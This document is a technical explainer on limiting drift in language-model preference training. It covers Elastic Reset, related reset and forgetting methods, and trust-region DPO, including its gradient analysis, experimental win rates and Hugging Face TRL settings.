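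But in this toy example, Elastic Reset necessarily does worse than the run that stopped after 22 steps. The curve of useful weight against drift bends downwards because the early steps bring the most benefit. The restart point is an average of points on that curve, so it lies below the curve. Training after the reset approaches the original curve but never crosses it, so limiting drift by averaging is not enough by itself to beat early stopping.

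The paper reports a stronger result, higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. If that holds, language models must differ from the toy example in some way that favours resets.

Noise is one candidate, because averaging cancels some of the wandering if the drift weight takes random steps up or down instead of climbing steadily. In the long run, the useful weight just before a reset is then 9.54, against 9.51 for an uninterrupted run stopped at the same typical drift. The difference has changed sign, but it is tiny. Real training noise may matter more. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) describes how small batches make generation quality swing widely during language model fine-tuning, and how a moving average of the weights smooths those swings but lags behind the policy. The paper proposes a correction that removes the lag. Elastic Reset depends on the lag, because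 resetting the policy to an average that had caught up with it would not undo any drift.

Another possible explanation is that forgetting is selective, so partially returning to earlier weights removes the harmful changes more thoroughly than the useful ones. Research before Elastic Reset gives this some support.

### Forgetting on purpose

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) group several training methods under the name *forget-and-relearn* in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. A forgetting step lowers the network's accuracy on its training data but preserves some of what it had learned. Training then resumes. They hypothesize that repeating this cycle strengthens whatever is useful under many different conditions, provided the forgetting step mostly preserves it.

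They tested the second part directly with a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. One tenth of the training examples had random labels, so the network could only memorize those. At each training step, they damaged a copy of the network, for example by setting its small weights to zero and rewinding the others to their initial values. The damaged copies lost more accuracy on the mislabelled digits than on the correctly labelled ones, even when the undamaged network matched every label in both groups.

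A language experiment showed the same pattern. A network learned messages for 32 objects, half of them in a regular code with one symbol for each shape and one for each colour, and half in a scrambled code. Every kind of damage tested made the network lose more of the scrambled code than of the regular one.

If a trick for fooling a reward model is like a memorized label, and grammar is like the regular code, then a partial return to the start should remove more of the trick than of the grammar. This is only an analogy, and the two settings differ greatly. The networks were tiny and had no pretraining, and the researchers damaged weights instead of averaging them over time. A reward model's errors can also be systematic. For example, a general bias toward long answers is a regular pattern that a policy can relearn after each reset as quickly as anything useful.

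Zhou and colleagues also show that a reset can be too gentle. An earlier method called knowledge evolution, which repeatedly reinitializes part of a network, did worse than uninterrupted training given equal computation. The researchers attribute this to the network having nothing to relearn, since its training accuracy stayed near 100 percent after each reset from the second generation on. Reinitializing the later layers, which hold more of the information about difficult examples, beat uninterrupted training on small datasets. It also brought a significant gain on the image collection Tiny-ImageNet, but none on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

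Resets had already helped in reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. In an extreme case, they let an agent collect 100 data points on a simulated running task and updated it 100,000 times on them. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more steps of experience.

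The fault lay in the network and not in the data. When the researchers gave a new network the experience that a failing agent had gathered, the new network learned quickly. So they reinitialized some or all of each agent's layers at set intervals and kept the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience. On 26 Atari games, resets raised the aggregate score from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks, the scores of two algorithms rose from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. (These are interquartile means, averages over the middle half of the results.)

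Performance drops after each reset but recovers fast, within a few thousand steps in one task. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to the buffer, and periodically emptying it hurt performance badly. Ordinary RLHF has no such buffer, because it samples new answers from the current policy and discards the old ones. Elastic Reset instead keeps past progress in the averaged weights. According to the paper's abstract, this average is why the policy recovers quickly.

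The two methods also discard different parts of what the model has learned. In a game-playing agent, the early learning is the problem, so the reset replaces it with random weights. Elastic Reset discards a language model's recent learning, since the developer wants to preserve its earliest weights.

### The translation game

The first test of Elastic Reset used a task that Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* to make language drift visible. One small model translates a French image caption into English, and another translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption, so the reward doesn't require the intermediate text to remain English.

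The game is a useful test because human translations exist for all three languages. The German and the English can therefore be graded separately with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with a human translation. German BLEU tracks the training target, while English BLEU tracks an ability that the first model had before the game and that does not affect the reward. English BLEU is thus a retention test in the strict sense, though only of one ability and only on image captions.

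| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English-to-German model trains | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models train, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both train, with an added reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both train, with added rewards for plausible English and for matching the image | 26.24 | 27.86 |

In the last two rows, Lee and colleagues used different text collections (WikiText103 and MS COCO captions) to judge how plausible the English was, so the gap between the rows is not all due to the images. With WikiText103 in both cases, adding the image reward raised English BLEU from 21.63 to 23.65 and German BLEU from 26.88 to 27.87.

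Unconstrained training raised the German score by 8 points but lowered the English score by 15, a large drift for a modest gain in reward. Judged by German scores alone, it still looks better than training only the second model. The constrained runs drifted less and earned more reward, so in this game keeping the English intact also improved the German. Real models also differ in this way from the two-weight toy, where drift did not harm the task. If damaged language interferes with learning, repairing it can raise the reward too.

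*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) introduced a kind of periodic reset to this game. The method draws on research into how languages evolve as each generation learns from a limited number of examples. Each cycle starts by copying the current model. The copy, called the *teacher*, trains on the task for a fixed number of steps and then produces English messages. The original model, called the *student*, learns to imitate those messages for a limited time. The next cycle starts from the student, and the teacher is discarded. Because the imitation is limited, the student picks up the regular part of what the teacher learned but tends not to pick up its oddities.

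In their version of the game, training without protection raised German BLEU by 11.3 points from 15.7 and cut English BLEU by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 and kept English BLEU at the level of the pretrained models. The main alternative mixed the original supervised training into the game with an adjustable weight. With a weight of 0.1, it raised German BLEU by 11.8 points, but its English drifted. With weights of 1 and 5, its English stayed stable, but its German BLEU ended 0.9 and 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning, respectively. Varying the weight gives a series of points on the reward–drift graph, which allows a fairer comparison than any single setting would.

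The protection lasted only while the reset cycles continued. When the researchers stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary training, the language score immediately began to fall dramatically while the task score kept rising. The toy weight would likewise climb by 1 per step again if the resets stopped.

Elastic Reset uses a moving average of the policy where seeded iterated learning trains a student to imitate a teacher. The average lags behind the policy, much as the student lags behind the teacher, but it needs no generated dataset or second training phase. The fourth step of the algorithm has no counterpart in seeded iterated learning, where each student builds on the previous one and none returns to the pretrained model.

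A follow-up exposed a weakness that the first set of measurements had not shown. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, report that models from seeded iterated learning assigned lower probability to English written by people. Yet in the original experiments, a separate language model had found the messages from these models more probable than before, by 11 percent in log-likelihood. The models had come to write more predictable English and had become worse at predicting human English. Both numbers are reasonable measures of drift, and they disagreed. (Mixing in supervised training had a different weakness, a collapse late in training, and the follow-up combined the two methods to reduce both.)

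Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elastic Reset reached the state of the art on this benchmark. They describe the benchmark as small in scale; the translators of Lee and colleagues were one-layer recurrent networks with 256 units. The result matters because the task, unlike most preference training, has an independent test of the neglected ability. It is weaker evidence of how weight averaging behaves in a large model whose many abilities share the same weights.

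### From film reviews to a chatbot

The second experiment was closer to RLHF. It used IMDB film reviews, with positive sentiment as a stand-in for human preferences. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe this as a medium-scale mock task and report that Elastic Reset outperformed all their baselines.

A mock reward takes little compute, so researchers can run many methods to completion and compare whole curves. It is also much simpler than real preferences. A policy can satisfy a reward for positive sentiment with a small change in tone, which it learns early. Resets should do well in this case because the policy can quickly relearn that change. Preferences about accuracy or reasoning may require changes that build up slowly, and the toy example suggests that frequent resets would then hold the policy back.

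The third experiment used the method to train LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as a chatbot for technical questions. The paper reports that the chatbot performed better and was more aligned. This result is the most relevant of the three to current practice because LLaMA-7B is a general-purpose pretrained model with many abilities to lose. However, a model with 7 billion parameters was modest in size in 2023 and is small by today's standards.

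The experiments support Elastic Reset on models ranging from tiny translators to a usable chatbot, and on three different rewards, but they all come from the researchers who proposed the method. The translation game also showed that drift measures have limits. A model that has moved halfway back to its starting weights has not necessarily recovered half of what it lost, so a chatbot still needs retention tests. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) made a comparison of this kind and found model averaging surprisingly effective, though averaging did not eliminate the tax.

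### Choosing when to reset

A developer has to choose the decay and the interval together, because how far a reset pulls the policy back toward the start depends on $d^{\,n}$, the starting model's share of the average at the reset. At a decay of 0.995, that share is 61 percent after 100 steps, 8 percent after 500 and under 1 percent after 1,000. A reset after 100 steps would undo most of the cycle's progress, while one after 1,000 steps would return the policy to roughly where it was 200 steps earlier and would barely limit drift.

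Experiments with seeded iterated learning point to a similar middle range. In a simpler game where one network describes objects to another, Lu and colleagues varied how long the teacher trained before the student imitated it. Short phases kept interrupting the learning, while long ones let the teacher drift before the student copied it. Intermediate lengths gave the best task and language scores. The best interval for one task may not suit another, since it depends on how fast reward and drift each build up.

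Ackermann and colleagues, who use hard updates of the reference, expect longer intervals to improve their method because each round then has more time to reach the flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate, though this takes more compute. In Elastic Reset, a long interval gives the policy time to recover its reward, but it also lets drift accumulate and weakens the next pull. Advice about reset intervals therefore does not transfer between the two methods.

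The developer also has to choose which weights to release. In the toy run, the policy just before a reset has nearly all of the useful change and almost twice the drift of the policy just after it. Ending training on a reset would therefore give a model with less drift but a poor reward. A developer can save checkpoints throughout the cycle and use the reward–drift graph to choose among them, but should then give every competing method the same choice. Otherwise, the resets will appear to produce a gain that comes from choosing a good checkpoint.

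Later methods have reused parts of Elastic Reset. WARP also averages weights and moves them back towards their starting point. Zhang and Ba (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026) also keep a moving average of the policy, but they use it as the reference in the KL penalty and never copy it into the policy. Their results therefore do not show whether pulling the policy back works. Neither do the hard-update experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, because the policy keeps its weights at every reset.

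## Trust-region DPO: updating the reference during training

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) moves the reference towards the policy during training, whereas Elastic Reset moves the policy and leaves the reference unchanged. Like ordinary DPO, TR-DPO trains on a fixed dataset of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues posted the method in 2024 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They also applied the change to two other methods, IPO and KTO, to create TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

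KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) borrows from the two psychologists the principle that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. DPO and IPO compare the two answers in a pair, whereas KTO scores each answer separately. Write $u(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the reward that the policy implies for an answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_w\,\sigma(z-u(y_w))+\lambda_l\,\sigma(u(y_l)-z)\big]$$

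where $z$ is the average of $u$ over the policy's own answers, or $\beta$ times the KL to the reference. The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much preferred and rejected answers count. Training pushes preferred answers above $z$ and rejected ones below it.

### Two update rules

At each step, TR-DPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of pairs and updates the policy's weights $\theta$. It also updates the reference's weights $\phi$, with either a soft update after every step or a hard update every $\tau$ steps. Here $\alpha$ is the policy's share in the soft mixture, written $w$ earlier. The gradient never passes through the reference, so training cannot lower the loss by adjusting $\phi$.

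The soft update mixes the parameters of the policy and the reference, so the new reference's probabilities need not be a mixture of theirs. For example, if the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.8, a model with an equal mixture of their weights may not give it 0.5.

After a hard update, the reference stays frozen until the next copy, so it still limits how far the policy can move in between. A soft reference with $\alpha=0.6$ lags the policy by only two thirds of a step. For the margin $h$ to reach 40 nats, the policy would have to add 60 nats of margin in every step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the lag is nine steps, and 4.4 nats per step would be enough. A soft reference therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can eventually go, and at $\alpha=0.6$ the limit is so high that the reference barely constrains the policy.

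Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the name trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) because the policy trains within a range defined by the current reference, and that range moves when the reference is updated. Unlike trust-region policy optimization, TR-DPO does not cap the KL divergence of a policy update.

### The shrinking gradient

Trust-region DPO is motivated by a problem in DPO training: the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer usually fall. The loss does not require this, since a policy could also widen the margin by raising the preferred answer's probability a little and lowering the rejected answer's a lot. When both fall, probability shifts to answers outside the data, which Gorbatovski and colleagues associate with overoptimization.

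They then ask why training does not correct the leak, and look for the answer in the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the weight of the pair. It starts at 0.5, when policy and reference are equal, and shrinks as the margin grows. The curvature of the loss, which determines how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change, shrinks too. With $s=-\beta h$, the matrix of second derivatives is

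$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s+\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^{\top}\big]$$

and both terms go to zero with $\sigma(s)$. For $\beta=0.05$, the value used in the TR-DPO experiments on Pythia models, the factors are:

| Margin $h$ (nats) | Weight $\sigma(s)$ | $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
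| 20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The hypothesis is that if training begins by lowering the probability of good answers, the loss flattens and makes the drop hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference sets $h$ to zero. For a pair with a margin of 40 nats, this returns the weight from 0.12 to 0.5, which makes the gradient about four times as large.

The researchers recorded the weights during training and found them higher with larger $\alpha$ and smaller $\tau$, as the formula implies, which confirms the first half of the argument. The second half, that a stronger gradient reverses the fall, is harder to accept, because the renewed gradient points the same way as the old one. It still widens the gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$, but it doesn't favour doing so by raising $y_w$.

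The margin can grow further when the reference is updated, as an invented example shows. Suppose the margin on a pair grows by 0.1 nats per step when the pair's gradient weight is 0.5, and proportionally more slowly at lower weights. With $\beta=0.05$ and a frozen reference, the margin reaches 44 nats after 1,000 steps and 58 after 2,000. Copying the policy into the reference every 100 steps raises these to 89 and 177 nats. If the probabilities of both responses were falling as the margin grew, the faster growth alone would make them fall faster.

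Lowering $\beta$ can also keep the weight from vanishing, without moving the reference. At $\beta=0.01$, a margin of 40 nats leaves the weight at 0.40. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ preserves the curvature, but found that it did not match the moving reference on judged quality at equal KL from the starting model. So something other than the size of the weight must be helping.

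The IPO results are also hard to explain with the curvature argument. One of the two terms in IPO's second derivative shrinks as the policy approaches its target margin, but the researchers acknowledge that the other has no inherent tendency to shrink. A refresh sets a new target for IPO, a further $1/(2\beta)$ nats away, which is a simpler explanation for training speeding up again. The researchers did not derive the curvature for KTO and relied on experiments instead.

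Another possible explanation is that a hard update gives every pair the same weight, whatever the policy has learned about it. Before the copy, a pair with $h=40$ has a weight of 0.12, and a pair on which the policy has slipped to $h=-20$ has a weight of 0.73. Afterwards both have 0.5. These experiments use Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so this shift in weight between pairs may matter more than the overall increase. Reducing the weight of pairs that the policy keeps getting wrong would help if they are often mislabelled, but hurt if they are merely difficult.

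One sign of the predicted effect did appear in a real model, in a comparison of Pythia 2.8B trained with TR-DPO at $\beta=0.03$ and with DPO at $\beta=0.01$. These values put the two policies equally far from the starting model in KL. Preferred and rejected texts were both more probable under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability had shifted to other answers. The comparison supports the prediction but doesn't separate the effect of the refreshes from that of the larger $\beta$.

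### A decision problem with nine sequences

A real language model has too many possible answers outside the data to list. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore used a tiny decision problem from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where every sequence can be tracked. A recurrent network with three hidden units picks one of three actions at each step. The network first learns three sequences through 50 passes of supervised fine-tuning, then trains for 200 passes on one preference pair made of two of those sequences. The other seven sequences, including the third one from fine-tuning, count as outside the data.

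The researchers ran each method with 100 random seeds, using $\alpha=0.6$ for soft updates and $\tau=8$ for hard ones. With a frozen reference, DPO and IPO moved some probability to the seven outside sequences. With either kind of update, the probability of the outside sequences fell and that of the preferred sequence rose. Updating the reference in DPO and IPO can therefore redirect the lost probability towards the preferred sequence, at least in a network this small.

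KTO, by contrast, raised the probability of the preferred sequence even with a frozen reference, and the researchers saw no overoptimization for reference updates to correct. TR-KTO still beat KTO in most of the later tests on language models, so either KTO overoptimizes only in larger models or TR-KTO's gains have another source.

The toy problem's scoring also counts a policy as successful if it abandons the third fine-tuned sequence for the preferred one. The network had learned the third sequence, and no comparison marked it as bad. It presumably held most of the outside probability at the start of preference training. In a language model, the same change could mean losing an ability outside the training target.

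### Dialogue and summaries

The first tests on language models used Pythia, a family of open research models, at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The datasets were Anthropic-HH, in which people compared assistant replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred texts, then trained it for one pass over the comparisons.

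GPT-4 then compared the outputs of the moving-reference and frozen-reference models on 500 test prompts. The settings were $\alpha=0.6$ and $\tau=512$ throughout, with $\beta=0.05$ for DPO and KTO and $\beta=0.01$ for IPO. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the moving reference.

| Loss | Parameters | HH, soft | HH, hard | TL;DR, soft | TL;DR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
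| DPO | 2.8B | 42.4 / 25.2 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 23.4 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 11.8 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 10.6 / 42.0 |
| DPO | 6.9B | 35.0 / 24.4 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 23.0 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 12.2 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 9.6 / 41.0 |
| DPO | 12B | 40.0 / 24.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 26.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 11.2 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 12.4 / 45.6 |
| IPO | 2.8B | 43.2 / 22.4 / 34.4 | 45.4 / 22.4 / 32.2 | 43.2 / 11.4 / 45.4 | 45.8 / 9.6 / 44.6 |
| IPO | 6.9B | 39.0 / 23.2 / 37.8 | 41.0 / 20.2 / 38.8 | 39.2 / 12.6 / 48.2 | 52.5 / 9.6 / 38.2 |
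| IPO | 12B | 34.2 / 30.0 / 35.8 | 36.0 / 27.6 / 36.4 | 39.4 / 12.2 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 14.4 / 38.2 |
| KTO | 2.8B | 37.4 / 28.2 / 34.4 | 40.4 / 26.0 / 33.6 | 46.2 / 11.6 / 42.2 | 45.0 / 16.4 / 38.6 |
| KTO | 6.9B | 36.6 / 26.4 / 37.0 | 35.8 / 26.4 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 12.8 / 40.2 | 50.8 / 13.4 / 35.8 |
| KTO | 12B | 37.6 / 28.2 / 34.2 | 40.8 / 27.2 / 32.0 | 41.8 / 16.6 / 41.6 | 50.8 / 15.0 / 34.2 |

The paper's introduction reports win-rate improvements of 8.4 percent for DPO, 14.3 percent for IPO and 15 percent for KTO on TL;DR. These figures are wins minus losses for the 6.9-billion-parameter model with hard updates. Against DPO, TR-DPO won 49.4 percent of comparisons and lost 41.0 percent, a difference of 8.4 points. If each tie counts as half a win, TR-DPO's win rate is 54.2 percent, or 4.2 points above even.

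Hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in 15 of the 18 cases, and soft updates in 10 of 18. The researchers chose the two settings by testing a range of values on the smallest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, using the same two datasets, which inflates that model's scores. Results at the two larger sizes give decent support for hard updates, which came out ahead in 9 of 12 cases, but none for soft updates, which did so in 5 of 12.

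With 500 prompts, chance alone can shift wins minus losses by about 8 points in either direction. Nine of the 36 cells favour the moving reference by more than that, and two, both soft updates of IPO on TL;DR, favour the frozen one. The paper reports two different results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH using DPO with hard updates. The main table gives 39.8 percent wins and 36.8 percent losses, a lead of 3 points, while other tables give 41.8 and 34.2, a lead of nearly 8.

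The significance tests also somewhat overstate the evidence. For DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, Gorbatovski and colleagues report $p\approx 0.049$ for both update rules from Fisher's exact test. This value comes from treating wins and losses as two independent samples of 500, but they are counts from the same 500 comparisons. A one-sided sign test, which uses only the comparisons with a winner, gives $p\approx 0.11$. The soft-update result on HH remains significant under the sign test, with $p\approx 0.006$ instead of 0.0007.

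The hard-update policy produced the largest gains in the table, but it is unclear why, because the published settings leave little training after the reference changes. The TL;DR data contain 73,396 pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes 573 steps. With $\tau=512$, the reference changes once, with 61 steps remaining. The learning rate falls steadily to zero, so those 61 steps account for less than 2 percent of the learning rate summed over the run. If these runs used the published settings, the hard-update policy trained exactly like its frozen counterpart for the first 512 steps.

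So little training seems unlikely to change so many verdicts. Part of the gain may come from differences between training runs, which a test on 500 prompts cannot detect. HH runs last 1,256 steps, with the policy copied into the reference at steps 512 and 1,024, and hard updates mostly lead by smaller margins there.

A printed example gives some idea of what a win looks like. A user asks whether the Red Cross takes a donor's blood pressure. Models trained with ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO wrongly answer that it does not. Five of the six moving-reference models answer correctly, but TR-KTO with hard updates makes the same mistake. In the TL;DR example, TR-IPO with hard updates produces a summary that copies several sentences of the post word for word. These two examples prove little, but they are a reminder that the judge is comparing whole answers from fairly weak models.

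### Llama 3 as a general assistant

Experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model test the method better because the reference moves much more often. The UltraFeedback preference data contain 61,135 pairs, so one pass takes about 478 steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues used $\tau=32$, which copies the policy into the reference 14 times, and $\alpha=0.8$, which keeps the reference within a quarter of a step of the policy.

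The experiments started from two models. Base was the pretrained model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and Instruct was Meta's own Instruct model. The Instruct experiments also used new preference data, made by generating eight answers to each prompt and using PairRM, a small ranking model, to select the best and worst.

The next table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled, which corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

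| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2: frozen | Soft | Hard | Arena-Hard: frozen | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Base | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Base | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
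| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |

Before preference training, the Base model scored 8.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and the Instruct model 24.9. On Base, TR-DPO nearly doubled the gain over the starting model, from 9.7 to 19.2 points, and TR-IPO more than tripled it. The standard deviations are about 0.8 points, so these differences are too large to be sampling noise. TR-KTO gained far less at these settings, though other values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ raised it to 20.7.

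The Arena-Hard gains are smaller and less certain. The researchers describe their improvements on both benchmarks as consistent and statistically significant, but on Arena-Hard the 95 percent intervals of the frozen and moving versions overlap in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions are both forms of TR-DPO on Base and hard-update TR-KTO on Instruct. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and the moving reference scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, hard-update TR-DPO on Instruct scored 0.2 points below ordinary DPO.

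The frozen-reference scores come from Meng, Xia and Chen's paper introducing SimPO, another preference method. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the experimental setup and trained only the moving-reference versions, so the reported gain includes the effect of any difference in code, random seed or text sampling between the two groups. They also tried many values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ on AlpacaEval 2, and the table uses the values that scored best on that benchmark for DPO and IPO. That choice does not explain the whole improvement, because hard-update TR-DPO on Base beat the frozen score at all five update intervals they tried, from 16 to 256 steps.

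All the results in both tables also depend on GPT-4's judgments. The researchers acknowledge this and ask whether automatic judges suit such comparisons. Length bias probably does not explain the results, at least for DPO, since TR-DPO generally wrote shorter answers than DPO on HH at a similar KL from the starting model. But no humans rated the answers, and a policy trained further towards UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come largely from GPT-4, may also have learned more of GPT-4's particular preferences.

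### Using it in practice

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for preference training, supports the method through three settings listed in its *DPO Trainer* documentation. `sync_ref_model` turns on reference updates, which are off by default. `ref_model_mixup_alpha` sets the policy's share of the mixture (0.6 by default), and `ref_model_sync_steps` sets the number of steps between updates (512 by default).

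The library combines the two rules that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested separately. In a 2025 copy of the Hugging Face source code, a function checks after each training step whether the step number is a multiple of the interval. If it is, the function multiplies every reference weight by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ times the corresponding policy weight. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the interval is 512 steps, which matches neither rule from the paper. A developer has to set the interval to 1 to reproduce the soft update, or set $\alpha$ to 1 to reproduce the hard update.

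In a long run, a reference updated with TRL's defaults lags the policy by about 597 steps on average, compared with 256 for hard updates every 512 steps and less than one for the soft rule. If the policy's margin over the old reference is 40 nats and the margin changes in proportion to the weights, the default update leaves 16 nats. At $\beta=0.05$, this raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.31, whereas a hard update would raise it to 0.5. A run shorter than 512 steps, such as one pass over UltraFeedback in batches of 128, never updates the reference, even with updates enabled.

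EasyDeL, another training library, has the same switch but defaults to a 90 percent mixture every 64 steps, which is close to a hard update. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also describes an option, again off by default, that replaces the reference every 400 steps with the lag-corrected moving average proposed by Block and Zhang. Two developers who both report using "reference updates" may have kept their models close to the starting model to very different degrees, so reports need to include the numerical settings.

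TRL logs the reward margin $\beta h$ relative to the current reference, so the margin drops at every reference update even though the policy has not changed. The logged probability of the preferred answers does not depend on the reference, so it remains comparable throughout training. The argument for TR-DPO is also about this probability, and a developer can watch it to see whether preferred answers stop losing probability after an update.

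Updating the reference model adds little computation. Gorbatovski and colleagues timed one pass over UltraFeedback. Soft updates lengthened training by 4.0 percent for DPO, 6.9 percent for IPO and 7.4 percent for KTO, while hard updates added between 2.9 and 3.7 percent. Peak memory stayed about the same as in ordinary training with both models loaded.

Because the reference in ordinary DPO never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then remove it from memory. With a moving reference, those stored values would be out of date after the first update, and TRL does not allow precomputing them in that case. Keeping the reference loaded takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each.

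TRL also doesn't allow reference updates for most training with adapters, the small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of the full model. This setup usually has no separate reference model to update, because TRL computes the reference's probabilities with the adapter switched off.

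## What trust-region DPO keeps and loses

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how far their models drifted and how well they did on tests unrelated to the preference data, but not on the same model. They measured drift on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on HH and ran the unrelated tests on Llama 3.

### Quality at equal drift

To measure drift, the researchers trained Pythia with several values of $\beta$, using $\alpha=0.6$ for soft updates and $\tau=512$ for hard ones. For each run, they computed the KL divergence from the starting model over the whole HH test set. They scored quality by having GPT-4 grade answers to 150 provocative test prompts from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness, and averaging the grades.

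At low KL, models trained with frozen and moving references score about the same. As KL grows, the frozen-reference models start to get worse, while the moving-reference models keep improving for longer and reach a higher peak. This pattern holds for DPO, IPO and KTO. It is the paper's best evidence that moving the reference does more than weaken the penalty, since lowering $\beta$ with a frozen reference only moves the policy along the lower curve of score against KL.

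The higher peak is also further from the starting model, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ for quality will end up with more drift under TR-DPO than under DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this drift in return for the better grades. In their survey of DPO methods, Liu and colleagues say the reference updates prevent excessive divergence. That can be true of the KL to the latest reference, but the drift curves show the opposite for the KL to the starting model.

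The quality score is a narrow measure. The prompts are provocative, which favors careful replies, and because the score averages five grades, a gain in harmlessness can offset a loss of detail. The researchers report significant gains over DPO in coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness at $\alpha=0.5$ and $0.6$ and at $\tau=512$ and $1{,}024$. They don't report a significant gain in detail, which would fit TR-DPO's shorter answers.

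At equal KL, TR-DPO scored better than DPO even though it left rejected texts more probable. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from this that keeping probability from shifting to answers outside the data matters more than making rejected answers less probable. That seems reasonable, though it rests on one comparison with one dataset.

Drift also reduces the variety of a model's answers. The researchers measured this with Self-BLEU, which measures how much the answers share wording, so a higher score means less variety. Lowering $\beta$ made the answers less varied under every method. At equal Self-BLEU, answers from models trained with the moving reference again got better grades, so the moving reference improves the trade-off between quality and variety without removing it.

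At $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.01$, the language of the TR-DPO policy degraded. It repeated words, which made its answers longer than expected. This was the lowest $\beta$ in the comparison, and at this $\alpha$ the reference follows the policy almost immediately.

### Abilities outside the training target

The retention test was MixEval, a benchmark of 4,000 questions taken from existing tests. *MixEval* (2024) matched benchmark questions to real web queries so that scores would agree with people's rankings of chatbots. This is a drawback for measuring retention, because a skill that few web users ask about gets few questions. *FineInstructions* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data, lists how many MixEval questions come from each source. These counts are consistent with the TR-DPO results, in which every GPQA and WinoGrande score is a multiple of 25.

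The table shows some of the DPO results for the two Llama 3 starting models, with soft updates at $\alpha=0.8$ and hard updates at $\tau=32$. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA test academic knowledge, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

| Test | Questions | Base: before | DPO | Soft | Hard | Instruct: before | DPO | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
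| All of MixEval | 4,000 | 64.76 | 71.16 | 71.06 | 71.25 | 74.65 | 75.66 | 76.11 | 75.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 185 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 44.9 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
| BBH | 115 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
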